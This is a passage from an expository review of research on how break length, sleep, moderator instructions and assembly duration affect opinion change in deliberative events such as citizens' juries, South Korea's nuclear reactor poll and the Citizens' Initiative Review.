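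Averages like these are too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Dodds and colleagues' review lists 39 experiments, and we can check for this bias because 15 of them come from unpublished doctoral dissertations. Of those 15, 11 (73%) reported a benefit for at least some people, compared with 18 of the 24 published experiments (75%). If journals had been rejecting failures, the published rate should be clearly higher. This check is crude, though, because five of the 11 unpublished successes come from a single dissertation, and two others come from experiments whose groups already differed before anyone took a break.

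The evidence on the length of the break is much weaker. Dodds and colleagues conclude that length makes little difference up to 15 minutes, that the benefit then peaks at about 30 minutes and falls towards the hour, and that breaks of three and a half hours or more help again. None of the theories predicts this pattern, which comes mostly from comparing experiments that used different tasks.

Comparisons within single experiments also give little support to the idea that longer breaks work better. In Silveira's first experiment, 14 of 25 people solved the chain puzzle after a 30-minute break and 16 of 24 after three and a half hours, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a 1992 experiment with anagrams, people who returned after 24 hours did better than people who had worked straight through. Dodds and colleagues count this as evidence that 24 hours is better than 20 minutes,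 but they also report that people who returned after 20 minutes did not differ reliably from either group.

Hardly any experiment has tested breaks longer than a day. In the oldest experiment on the list, from 1938, Catharine Patrick asked people to propose a scientific method for studying the effects of heredity and environment. One group answered on the spot. The other took the question home with a diary and came back two or three weeks later, and a panel of scientists rated its proposals more highly. But Patrick didn't tell the diary group to stop thinking about the question, so its members may have spent more hours on it. The same problem affects the month-long gaps between assembly weekends, when members can read and talk as much as they like.

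### The dispute over unconscious thought

If the mind can work on a problem unconsciously, distracting people might be better than letting them think. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made this claim in a 2006 paper in *Science*, and newspapers and broadcasters passed it on as advice. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) describes the kind of experiment behind it. People read 12 statements about each of four imaginary cars, such as "Nabusi has good mileage". They then spend a few minutes either thinking about the cars or doing an unrelated puzzle, and choose a car. The best car is the one with the most good features.

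Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that distracted people chose better when the cars had many features. They explained that conscious thought can handle only a few facts at a time, whereas unconscious thought has far more capacity. In six experiments by supporters of the theory, 62% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had thought about it. An effect that large would be a strong reason not to deliberate, at least about complicated choices. The city could give residents the facts and then a distracting task instead of a discussion.

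Other laboratories got mixed results. In 2011, Strick, Dijksterhuis and colleagues pooled 92 studies and found a small average advantage for distraction (g = 0.22, where g is a measure similar to d). They argued that the effect appears only under certain conditions. It was larger when people saw pictures of the options, when the distraction was a word-search puzzle, and when the period of thought or distraction was short. The last finding is odd if the unconscious mind is using that time to work through a large amount of information.

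Nieuwenstein and colleagues then ran an experiment that met all of these conditions, with 399 psychology students in Amsterdam. Each student chose once between cars and once between apartments, making one choice after thinking and the other after being distracted by a word search for three minutes. They chose the best option 61.9% of the time after distraction and 58.2% of the time after thinking, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using only each student's first choice, Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that the results were almost eight times as likely if distraction has no effect as if it has the effect its supporters had reported.

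They also pooled 61 published comparisons, including their own. Of these, 45 found no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured thinking. The average slightly favoured distraction (g = 0.15), but the significant results in its favour all came from small studies. Small studies produce large effects in both directions by chance, but few of the large effects in the journals favoured thinking, which suggests that studies with such results went unpublished. After a standard correction for this, the average fell to 0.018.

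*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) pooled four studies of medical decisions and found no overall benefit from distraction. Doctors might seem good candidates for unconscious thought, since they have to combine many symptoms and have years of experience to draw on, and supporters had predicted that experts would benefit more than novices. Instead, distraction seemed to help novices slightly (d = 0.24) and harm experts slightly (d = −0.14), although each effect could be due to chance.

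Dijksterhuis and Strick defended the theory again in 2016, in *A Case for Thinking Without Consciousness*, and Gilhooly still counted the 2011 meta-analysis as evidence that breaks help. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* argues that people restructure a problem unconsciously during a break if the activity that fills it leaves them some spare mental capacity. Unconscious work may well help people come up with new ideas, but there is no good evidence that it works better than ordinary thinking when people have the facts in front of them and need to choose.

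The Amsterdam experiment also tested the effect of more thinking time. Half the students had to think for three minutes, while the other half could stop whenever they liked and took 23 seconds on average. The students who could stop chose the best option 56.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for the others. The extra time made little difference, probably because the students had already forgotten many of the 48 facts and could not look them up again.

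### Sleep and hidden rules

Sleep could do more than a waking break because the sleeping brain replays recent memories. This replay seems to help stabilise new memories, a process called consolidation. Some researchers think replay also reorganises memories, so that people wake up able to see a pattern they missed the day before.

The best-known evidence is an experiment by Wagner, Gais and colleagues (2004), who used a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut. People see a string of eight digits, each a 1, a 4 or a 9, and compare the first two. If the two are the same, they write that digit down. If they differ, they write down the third possible digit. They then compare what they wrote with the next digit in the string, and so on. For example, 11449494 produces the answers 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1, 9. Only the last answer counts. As *Differential Associations of Early- and Late-Night Sleep with Functional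 Brain States* explains, the researchers choose the strings so that the last three answers always mirror the three before them. The second answer is therefore the same as the last, and anyone who notices this can stop after two steps instead of seven.

Wagner and colleagues trained people on the puzzle and tested them again eight hours later. Of the 22 people who slept in between, 13 found the shortcut. Five did in each of two other groups of 22, one awake all night and the other awake during the day. Sleep gave no advantage to people who had not practised the puzzle, so the benefit did not come just from being more alert. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013), a review that Wagner co-wrote, reports that about 20% of people usually find the shortcut and that a night's sleep roughly tripled that rate.

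Sleep does not seem to help with other kinds of problem. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) showed 77 people videos of ten magic tricks and asked them to work out how each was done. They also gave them three classic puzzles, including one about joining nine dots with four straight lines. Some people then slept for three hours before trying again, while others stayed awake and played board games. Two more groups slept or played board games first, then made both attempts without a break. Comparing the groups separates the effect of sleeping between attempts from the effect of simply having slept.

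People worked out 2.7 tricks on average at the first attempt and another 1.4 at the second. Neither the break nor the sleep made a detectable difference. With only about 19 people in each group, a small effect could have gone undetected, but probably not one as large as Wagner's. Researchers from the same laboratory used a similar design with riddles, anagrams and pairs of pictures in which people had to spot a change. A three-hour break helped people solve the riddles, but sleeping during it helped no more than staying awake.

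The puzzles may explain the difference. In the number puzzle, people see the same pattern again and again before they go to bed, and the sleeping brain may be good at picking out such regularities. A magic trick has no repeated pattern, and people have to drop an assumption to solve it. Public questions are more like the magic tricks in this respect, since residents who discuss a congestion charge do not go through hundreds of near-identical cases.

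Some researchers have suggested that only certain stages of sleep help. Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave 103 people the number puzzle and then a 20-minute break in a dark room. Each person held a bottle, which would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, used much the same procedure with a different task. People had to learn which button to press for a cloud of moving dots, and could eventually get every answer right by looking at the dots' colour instead of their direction. Both teams excluded anyone who had found the shortcut before the break, then sorted the remaining people by the deepest sleep they had reached, where N1 is the lightest stage and N2 the next.

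| Deepest stage reached | Found the shortcut in Lacaux and colleagues | Found the shortcut in Löwe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 15 of 49 (31%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 14 of 22 (64%) |
| N2 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

N2 sleepers did worst in the first study and best in the second, even though Löwe and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that they would confirm the earlier finding. The different tasks may explain the conflict, but so may chance, because some of the groups were very small. Neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep, so the results may also reflect other differences between people who doze off easily in a laboratory and people who lie awake. Lacaux and colleagues found little sign of such differences. Of the 16 people who had found the shortcut before resting, only three then had N1 sleep without going deeper.

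In Lacaux and colleagues' study, people who found the puzzle's shortcut after the rest needed another 94 rounds on average to do so. If the nap helped, it made them more likely to notice the shortcut once they resumed the puzzle. By the same reasoning, a night's sleep at the end of a deliberation could be of little use if there is no session the next morning.

### Preferences, first impressions and cooling off

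Almost all of these tasks have a correct answer, or at least an agreed way of scoring. Even the "best" car was just the one with the most good features, although a family with three children might sensibly choose one with fewer good features but more seats. The incubation experiment closest to public policy was a 1990 study by Frankel, which Dodds and colleagues describe. Frankel asked people for ways to reduce problems such as alcohol abuse among teenagers. The ideas of people who took a break were more original than those of people who didn't, but no more numerous. That finding is useful when an assembly is drafting options, but we can't infer from it which option people would vote for after a break.

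*Should You Sleep on It?* (Karmarkar, Shiv and Spencer, 2017) had people read about several products and choose one 12 hours later. Some slept in between, and others were awake all day. Those who slept remembered the options more positively, but they were no keener to buy the one they chose and no more satisfied with their choice. This suggests that a night's sleep can improve people's mood about a decision without changing the decision much.

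Delay can also weaken the effect of first impressions. *First Impressions or Good Endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies in which 569 people opened boxes of objects as if at a garage sale. Every box had the same total value, but the valuable objects came at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. People who were asked soon afterwards strongly preferred the boxes that had started well, while people who were first asked the next day liked all three kinds equally. Those who had already given an opinion soon after opening the boxes kept their preference for a good start.

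In the previous section, a short wait did not stop philosophers from being swayed by the order in which they read moral dilemmas. A night's delay did remove an order effect in the studies described here, but only if people had not already committed themselves. An organiser who takes a straw poll on the first evening may therefore be locking in whatever impression the first speaker made. The studies don't show whether sleep or just the passage of time was responsible, so an afternoon might work as well as a night.

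Anger fades too, and negotiators often recommend a cooling-off period for this reason. Economists study this effect with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers, giving up money to punish someone who treated them unfairly. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made people wait about ten minutes before they answered. The share of low offers accepted rose from under 20% without the wait to between 60% and 80% with it.

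That is a far bigger shift than any in the experiments on moral dilemmas, and although the paper's title mentions sleep, participants waited only ten minutes. If ten minutes is enough for people to calm down, a weekend should be too. But the effect is not reliable. In a large online experiment, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2015), *Cooling Off in Negotiations*, found that a 24-hour wait reduced rejections when people were dividing lottery tickets, but not when they were dividing cash.

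It's also unclear which answer is better. A person who accepts a low offer after ten minutes may have stopped being spiteful or stopped caring about fairness. The same ambiguity would arise if residents who were furious about the congestion charge on Friday had accepted it by Sunday.

The boldest claim about sleep and judgment is that sleep can reduce prejudice. In *Unlearning Implicit Social Biases During Sleep*, Hu, Antony and colleagues (2015) trained 40 people to link women with science and black faces with positive words, playing a different sound during each kind of training. The participants then napped while the researchers quietly played one of the two sounds. The bias whose training had been paired with that sound stayed lower than the other, and the difference was still there a week later.

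Humiston and Wamsley (2019) repeated the procedure with 31 students and found no effect right after the nap or a week later. Their sample was small, but it gave a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so the original result was probably a fluke or a large overestimate. Even a successful replication would not have shown that ordinary sleep reduces prejudice, because the method involved training people first and then playing the right sound while they slept.

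Very few studies have tested breaks on moral or political questions that people disagree about. The study of moral judgments across three sessions, described in the previous section, comes fairly close, but it had no group that answered the same questions in one sitting, so it can't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of answering three times. None of the experiments above compared a one-night break with a break of several weeks among people who spent the same number of hours deciding a contested public question.

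## Which part of a deliberative event changes opinions

Surveys at the start and end of a deliberative event show how far opinions moved, but not when. A few researchers have surveyed the same people several times along the way. If most of the movement happens while people are learning about the subject, organisers may be able to cut other steps without much effect on the conclusions. If it happens in the weeks between meetings, holding the meetings closer together is more likely to change them.

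### Hearing evidence, going home and talking it over

The best-known study of this kind is Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), which followed a citizens' jury on an environmental issue in Queensland, Australia. The 12 jurors gave their opinions at the start, after hearing the evidence, and after the formal discussion. They changed their minds more while hearing the evidence than while discussing it. Goodin and Niemeyer attribute this to "deliberation within", meaning that someone who hears both sides can argue the question through in their own head.

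Twelve people is a small sample, and a single survey in the middle can't show what happened between the evidence and the discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, therefore surveyed 47 people on three Scottish juries four times each. The juries considered how Scotland should decide about wind farms, and each met on two Saturdays, two or three weeks apart. On the first Saturday, jurors questioned five witnesses. On the second, they held their discussion and agreed on a list of principles. The table gives the average opinion at each survey, where higher scores are more favourable.

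| Opinion scale | Start | After the evidence | After the break | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | 2.64 | −0.47 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
| Wind farms in the local area (−14 to 14) | 0.17 | −2.19 | −2.00 | −2.53 |
| Wind farm planning (−14 to 14) | 3.85 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 0.91 |

On every scale, at least three-quarters of the net change came on the first Saturday. The evidence and the discussion took equally long, so duration doesn't explain the difference.

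Average opinions barely changed during the break, although 88% of the jurors used it to look things up or to talk to friends and family. On the first scale, this was because two opposite shifts nearly cancelled out. The jury in Coldstream became 1.07 points more favourable and the jury in Aberfeldy 1.11 points less favourable. With 15 and 18 jurors, both shifts could easily be due to chance. The study therefore provides no evidence that a few weeks at home change opinions in a consistent direction, but it is too small to rule out an effect.

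The effect of the evidence also varied greatly between the juries. On the first scale, the 14 jurors in Helensburgh account for two-thirds of the shift on the first Saturday. A developer was planning a wind farm nearby, and many of the jurors had not known about it. The recruiters found that most of the people who did not turn up there were moderate supporters of wind power, and the one supporter on the jury reported feeling like "the only one". All three juries heard much the same evidence, so its effect must depend partly on who the jurors are and where they live.

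Longer assemblies have several breaks, so researchers have more chances to measure how opinions change during them. Suiter, Farrell and Harris, in *The Evolution of Citizens' Attitudes towards questions of Reform*, surveyed members of two Irish bodies at the start and end of each weekend. These were the Constitutional Convention, which ran for 14 months from 2012 and had 33 members of parliament and 66 citizens, and the Citizens' Assembly, which began in late 2016 and had 99 citizens. Comparing members' answers to the same question at the end of one weekend and the start of the next shows how their opinions changed at home. This comparison isn't possible if they answered the question only within one weekend because the next was about something else.

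### Why evidence seems to matter most

The evidence phase may have changed opinions more than the discussion because it came first. People who know little about a subject will probably change their minds most when they first learn about it, leaving less for later phases to change. In Queensland, the evidence phase also lasted three times as long as the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer reply that opinions did not change steadily in one direction or in proportion to the time spent. Thompson and colleagues point to citizens' assemblies in Canada where the evidence had the most influence on members' opinions, even though members held discussions both before and after it.

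The evidence phase also includes discussion. On the first Saturday in Scotland, jurors worked in groups to choose their questions, challenged the witnesses and chatted over lunch. Some of the change in the surveys that appears to come from evidence may have come from those conversations.

People may also listen differently when they know they will have to defend their opinions later. Thompson and colleagues, like Goodin and Niemeyer, think this is part of why the evidence has such a large effect. If they are right, an organiser who saw the results and cancelled the second Saturday could lose some of the effect of the first. An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Every group would hear the same witnesses, but only half the groups would expect a discussion afterwards, and everyone would answer the survey before any discussion.

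Some evidence suggests that reading alone changes opinions less than attending the event does. Thompson and colleagues describe a 2011 Irish mini-public in which a control group received the same information packs as the participants but never met, and changed their minds less. That difference could come from the discussion or from anything else the participants did at the event. In a Japanese deliberative poll on nuclear power, however, opinions began to change before anyone had met. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* reports that 32.6% of the 285 participants initially wanted to give up nuclear power entirely, and that this share had risen by the time they finished the briefing materials.

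Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* notes that researchers still disagree about whether information or discussion changes opinions more. The two effects are hard to separate because each makes the other more useful. For example, residents who have read the traffic forecasts have more to say about a congestion charge, and losing an argument about the charge gives them a reason to return to the forecasts.

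### South Korea's nuclear poll

The largest event with surveys at several stages was a deliberative poll that decided whether South Korea would finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to move the country away from nuclear power, and his government suspended construction when the reactors were nearly 30% complete. It then organised the poll and promised to follow the result.

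According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, organisers surveyed 20,000 people and invited 500 of them, chosen to match the population by age and sex and to reflect the balance of opinion on the reactors. Of these, 471 stayed to the end. Over 33 days they received a 70-page sourcebook, 11 video lectures and answers from experts on both sides. They then met for three days in October, in four sessions covering the general arguments, safety and the environment, the economy, and the final decision. Each session had presentations, an hour in groups of nine or ten, and questions to both sides.

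*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), which uses the poll to test an AI simulation, reports the poll's results among people who had chosen a side. Of these, 57.0% wanted to resume construction before the process, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after the three days together.

The percentages that make three days of discussion look ineffective leave out everyone who was undecided. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 people were undecided before the three-day meeting and only about 13 were afterwards. Combining these numbers with the percentages gives a rough count of each camp.

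| | Before the three days | After the three days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 202 | 271 | +69 |
| Stop construction | 139 | 187 | +48 |
| Undecided | 130 | 13 | −117 |

Support for resuming construction therefore rose from about 43% of all participants to about 58%. The percentage among those choosing a side stayed the same because both sides grew by the same proportion. If nobody switched sides, 59% of the people who made up their minds chose to resume construction, the same split as among those who had decided earlier. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, also reports that most people who were undecided before the process ended up supporting construction.

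People may well have switched sides in both directions, which these totals would not show. The organisers released individual answers only for the first survey, so outside researchers can't count the switches. The committee's chair said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). When every participant had to pick a side, the official result was 59.5% to 40.5%, and the government resumed construction.

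In a 2000 deliberative poll in Denmark on whether to adopt the euro, Involve reports that support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%. The share without an opinion fell from 18% to 1%, and support among those with an opinion rose from 55% to 57%. At least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once during the event. If the organisers had stopped early, they would have recorded some opinions that participants later changed, even though the overall balance hardly moved.

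The three days in South Korea seem to have helped people decide without greatly changing their priorities. Before and after the meeting, participants rated the importance of six considerations, including safety, the environment and the cost of electricity. Kim, Lee and Ngumo found a significant change in only one, the effect on regional and national industry. *A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) reports that the average score on knowledge questions rose over the whole process, from 2.8 to 4.8 and then to 6.0. People can evidently learn a lot without much shift in the balance between the two sides.

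If South Korea had skipped the meeting and counted only the participants who already had an opinion, it would have reached the same decision by almost the same margin. But more than a quarter of the participants would have had no say, and nobody could have known beforehand that they would split like the rest. If 100 of the 117 undecided people who made up their minds had chosen to stop construction, the vote would have been 239 to 219 in favor of stopping.

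The meeting also left little time for discussion. Groups of nine or ten met for four hours, which gives each person about 25 minutes to speak, and they spent part of that time agreeing on questions for the experts. Many participants complained that it was too short. The poll is therefore weak evidence about what a long discussion would do.

The final survey shows how much timing can matter even when the vote is stable. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) analysed participants' written suggestions for what the government should do next. Many wanted it to protect or compensate people living near the reactors. The study materials had barely mentioned this beyond one sentence of about five seconds in a video lecture, but a speaker against construction had discussed the suffering of local residents in a presentation just before the survey. Kim and Yim conclude that participants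 gave too much weight to what they had heard last. Participants may instead have found it a good point, and repeating the survey a few days later would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The speech did not noticeably help the speaker's side in the vote.

### Asking for opinions at the start

*Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2014) shows that one instruction from the moderator can make a large difference to how much people change their minds, even when groups talk for equally long. On two evenings in March 2012, 122 students in Geneva discussed whether foreigners who had lived there for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. They talked in 12 groups for about 75 minutes, without a briefing or experts.

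The experimenters randomly assigned the students to three procedures. In four groups, the moderator began by asking everyone to state and justify a position. In another four, the moderator asked them to introduce themselves without taking a position. In the remaining four, students first discussed relevant values and facts, and took positions after about 40 minutes. The table shows how opinions changed on a scale of 0 to 10. Increases and decreases both count as positive in the average size of change.

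| Procedure | Average size of change | Net change | Knowledge gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | 1.03 | +0.02 | yes |
| Reflection first | 1.20 | +0.07 | yes |
| No position asked for | 1.83 | −1.37 | none detected |

Students who did not have to take a position changed their minds most and turned against foreigners' voting rights, but their knowledge did not measurably increase. Their discussions were also worse by the researchers' standards. About 16% of their contributions had no real content, compared with 7% in the groups that took positions at the start.

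They were also much more influenced by the opinions the rest of their group started with. Baccaro and colleagues estimate that a student would move down by about 3.1 points if the other members typically started at 5, and up by about 1.4 if they typically started at 9. In the other two procedures, the group's starting opinion had no statistically significant effect. With only four groups per procedure, the exact numbers are uncertain.

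One explanation for the smaller changes is that people who have publicly defended a position don't want to lose face by dropping it. In the garage-sale experiments in the previous section, people who gave an early opinion also held on to their first impression. But early commitment is not always bad, since in Geneva it went with more relevant arguments and more learning. A large change of opinion is therefore not a sign of good deliberation, and a fast event that changes minds as much as a slow one may do so for worse reasons.

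Other parts of the procedure may matter less. Baccaro and colleagues describe a Finnish experiment on nuclear energy in which some groups ended with a secret ballot and others had to write a joint statement. Opinions changed by similar amounts in both kinds of group, but people who wrote a statement learned more. A fair comparison of a fast process with a slow one should therefore use the same opening instructions and the same way of deciding.

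### Discussion as repeated averaging

A simple mathematical model makes the difference between speeding up and shortening a discussion exact. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person has an opinion expressed as a number. In every round of discussion, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, including their own:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

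Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion after t rounds, and w_ij is the weight person i gives to person j. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same throughout.

Suppose two residents, Nadia and Owen, rate the congestion charge from 0 to 10. Nadia starts at 0 and Owen at 9. Nadia gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Owen's 0.2. Owen gives Nadia's opinion a weight of 0.4 and his own 0.6. After one round, Nadia's rating is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, and Owen's is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. The city will introduce the charge if their average rating is above 3.5.

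| Rounds completed | Nadia | Owen | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | approve |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 | approve |
| 2 | 2.52 | 3.96 | 3.24 | reject |
| 3 | 2.81 | 3.38 | 3.10 | reject |

The average falls because Owen listens to Nadia more than she listens to him. If they gave each other equal weight, it would stay at 4.5 however long they talked. With these weights, the average after n rounds is

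$$3 + 1.5 \times 0.4^n$$

so it gets closer and closer to 3.

The two would reach the same numbers whether they held their rounds an hour or a month apart, because t counts rounds, not days. Cutting the discussion from two rounds to one reverses the decision, but cutting it from three to two does not, because the average is already below 3.5 after two rounds.

How many rounds people need depends on how stubborn they are. Suppose Nadia gives Owen's opinion a weight of only 0.02, and he gives hers 0.04. Their opinions still converge on 3, but the average now takes 18 rounds to fall below 3.5. A group whose members hardly listen to one another could end its discussion wrongly believing that opinions have settled.

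Under the model, someone who knew the weights could work out that Nadia has twice as much influence as Owen and calculate the final result, (2 × 0 + 1 × 9) / 3 = 3, without a discussion. In practice nobody knows the weights, and estimating them would require watching people talk.

The model assumes that Nadia and Owen don't read, sleep, forget, talk to their neighbours or do anything else between rounds, so it gives no evidence that real discussions can be sped up safely. It also leaves out new information, so if both started at 4, they would stay there, even if a report on air pollution would have persuaded them both to support the charge. And because the model gives weights to people rather than arguments, Owen listens to Nadia just as much whether or not she has a good reason.

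DeGroot's model usually predicts that a group will eventually agree, but real groups often don't. Goyal and colleagues describe two later models meant to correct this. In Friedkin and Johnsen's model, people can stay partly attached to their original opinions, so some disagreement lasts. The other model assumes that people give extra weight to evidence they already agree with, which can produce polarisation.

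### Do people change places?

Goyal and colleagues argue that many of these models also fail to explain how deliberative polls reshuffle opinions. If everybody moved the same fraction of the way towards the average, the people most in favour of a proposal before a discussion would still be most in favour after it. In the 2022 poll on virtual worlds, the ranking of participants by opinion changed more among deliberators than among controls on 69 of 71 questions. In a 2023 poll on AI, run on the same platform in four countries, it did so on 41 of 44.

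As in the 2022 poll, the difference in 2023 was small, with a median tau of 0.327 for deliberators and 0.385 for controls. Ignoring ties, the median deliberator reversed the order of about 34 in every 100 pairs of ranked items, compared with about 31 for the median control, so most of the reordering would have happened without deliberation.

Averaging also can't explain why disagreement sometimes grows. In the 2022 poll, deliberators' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, while controls' opinions did so on only two. Weighted averaging should bring opinions closer together, at least when groups are formed at random, as they were here. Something in the briefings, expert panels or discussions must have moved people apart on those 28 questions.

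Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts of 116 groups from a third event, held with American colleges in 2021. A language model rated 6,232 statements on whether they supported the proposal, justified the speaker's point with examples or anecdotes, and added anything new. Support was rated from 0 to 2, and groups whose average was one point higher moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0-to-10 opinion scale. This link was stronger in groups whose statements were better justified. Whether the statements added anything new made no detectable difference.

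The link also held among people who said nothing on the topic, who made up about 28% of each group on average. For them, each extra point of support was associated with a shift of 1.2 points. Listening may therefore be enough to change people's minds, which would matter to anyone trying to save time by giving each person fewer turns. But the event had no control group, and the researchers did not assign arguments to groups. Some participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion.

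### Conformity or better judgment

If most opinion change happens before the formal discussion, and discussion makes people follow their group, there is a case for leaving the discussion out. Results from the Geneva groups that took no position at the start support it. Two students who happened to join different groups, one that favoured foreigners' voting rights and one that didn't, could end up further apart without either having heard a better argument. Extending this sort of discussion would only give people more time to conform.

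The problem could be worse in a group that starts out mostly agreeing. Several Helensburgh jurors said the group discussions had backed up their opinions. But some people there became more supportive of wind power and others more opposed, which doesn't fit simple conformity.

A defender of discussion can answer that thinking alone has its own bias. Landemore and Mercier, in *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, argue from the theory that people developed reasoning in order to argue with one another. If so, people are good at finding reasons for what they already believe and worse at finding reasons against it, unless somebody else supplies them. This fits the experiments by Tesser and Conlee, in which people who thought alone for longer became more extreme in their views. Reading the briefing pack alone may be quicker than a discussion, but nobody is there to supply the opposing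 reasons.

Some direct evidence also suggests that people respond to arguments in discussion. Thompson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,793 Americans sat at randomly assigned tables at 19 town hall meetings. The experiment separated participants' general ideology from their views on the specific topic, and found that arguments at the table explained the changes better than ideological polarisation did. People were most likely to change their minds when they thought the discussion was well informed. In Goyal and colleagues' transcripts, too, support was more strongly linked to opinion change when speakers justified it, whereas people who only wanted to fit in would not need justifications. This does not prove that people's judgment improved, however, because an anecdote can be persuasive without being a good reason.

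A more demanding test is whether people's conclusions fit their reasons. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) developed an index that measures whether pairs of participants who agree about the considerations also agree, to a similar degree, about what to do. If Owen copied Nadia's vote on the congestion charge but still disagreed with all her reasons, the index would tend to fall. The index rose in the vast majority of the 19 deliberative forums they studied, which conformity alone can't easily explain. However, a rise over a whole event could still come from the evidence as much as from the discussion.

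How much the index rose depended on conditions such as whether organisers had spent time building the participants into a group. Group-building would probably be among the first things organisers cut when short of time, because it doesn't teach participants about the topic. But if it makes people more ready to reason with one another, cutting it could make all the later discussion less useful.

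## Longer and shorter assemblies compared

Involve, the OECD and DemocracyNext all advise organisers to allow at least four days for an assembly. Involve sets a minimum of 30 hours over four days, but considers 45 hours over six days desirable. The OECD usually expects four full days, but accepts less if the organisers can justify it. DemocracyNext's planning guide, *Before the assembly*, also sets a minimum of four full days, often spread over several months.

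This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the advice draws on much the same experience. OECD staff compared existing guidelines and past events, reviewed the results with 14 practitioners, officials and academics, and then held a public consultation. One of the 14 was Iain Walker of newDemocracy, the foundation that published Redman and Carson's advice. The most common format in the OECD's data, the citizens' jury or panel, lasts 4.1 days on average, according to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė. A four-day minimum is therefore close to what organisers already do.

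Involve's reason for four days is that assemblies deal with complex and often contested questions. Some participants in the two citizens' juries that Barnes (1999) evaluated also complained that four days were not enough. These are sensible reasons for caution, but they don't show whether people who met for two days would have decided differently.

### Five days against three and a half

The best available comparison comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, an American mini-public on ballot measures, proposals that voters accept or reject directly. In each review, 20 to 24 citizens question experts and advocates from both sides, then write a statement for other voters with the most important facts and the arguments for and against. The first four reviews, in 2010 and 2012, lasted five days. To control costs, the organisers shortened the next eleven, held from 2014 to 2018, to three and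 a half days. Researchers surveyed all 15 panels, 318 people, and predicted that the longer ones would change more minds.

They did. Members of the five-day panels reported moving 1.42 points on average, on a five-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Members of the shorter panels reported moving 1.12 points. The standard deviation was 0.88, so

$$d = \frac{1.42 - 1.12}{0.88} = 0.34$$

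This gap is between a small and a medium effect by the usual convention. We would see the same gap if six more people in a panel of 20 had each moved by one point.

The researchers also asked members to rate the process. The table shows how much higher the five-day panels' ratings were, after adjusting for members' party and gender. "Analytic rigour" is how well members thought the panel had weighed the arguments, evidence and values on each side.

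| Measure | Lead of five-day panels, in points | Lead in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of opinion | 0.31 | 0.35 | yes |
| Learned enough to decide | 0.26 | 0.37 | yes |
| Fair, respectful discussion | 0.11 | 0.31 | no |
| Overall satisfaction | 0.18 | 0.23 | no |
| Analytic rigour | 0.10 | 0.14 | no |

Members of the longer panels gave an average rating of 4.83 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned enough, compared with 4.57 for the shorter panels. Both groups were very confident, but nobody tested whether the longer panels actually knew more.

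The biggest weakness of this comparison is that the long panels differed from the short ones in other ways. All four long panels were official reviews in Oregon, where the state mails every voter a pamphlet containing the panel's statement. Eight of the eleven shorter panels were unofficial pilots. Members of official panels also changed their minds more (1.35 points, against 1.09 in the pilots), perhaps because they took the job more seriously. The researchers tested length and official status separately, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from official status.

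The published averages allow a rough correction. The official panels had 156 members, of whom 96 sat for five days. The other 60 must have moved by about

$$\frac{156 \times 1.35 - 96 \times 1.42}{60} \approx 1.24$$

Among official panels, then, the gap between long and short falls from 0.30 points to 0.18, which is a d of about 0.2.

However, the true gap could be larger than 0.18, because the researchers did not measure opinion change the same way every year. In most years they asked members only at the end what they had originally thought, because the organisers did not want people to commit themselves early. People looking back tend to say they had been undecided, which makes their change look smaller. In 2014 the researchers asked beforehand and recorded more change. All five panels that year were short, and they included two of the three short official ones. There is no good way to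 work out how much larger the true gap might be.

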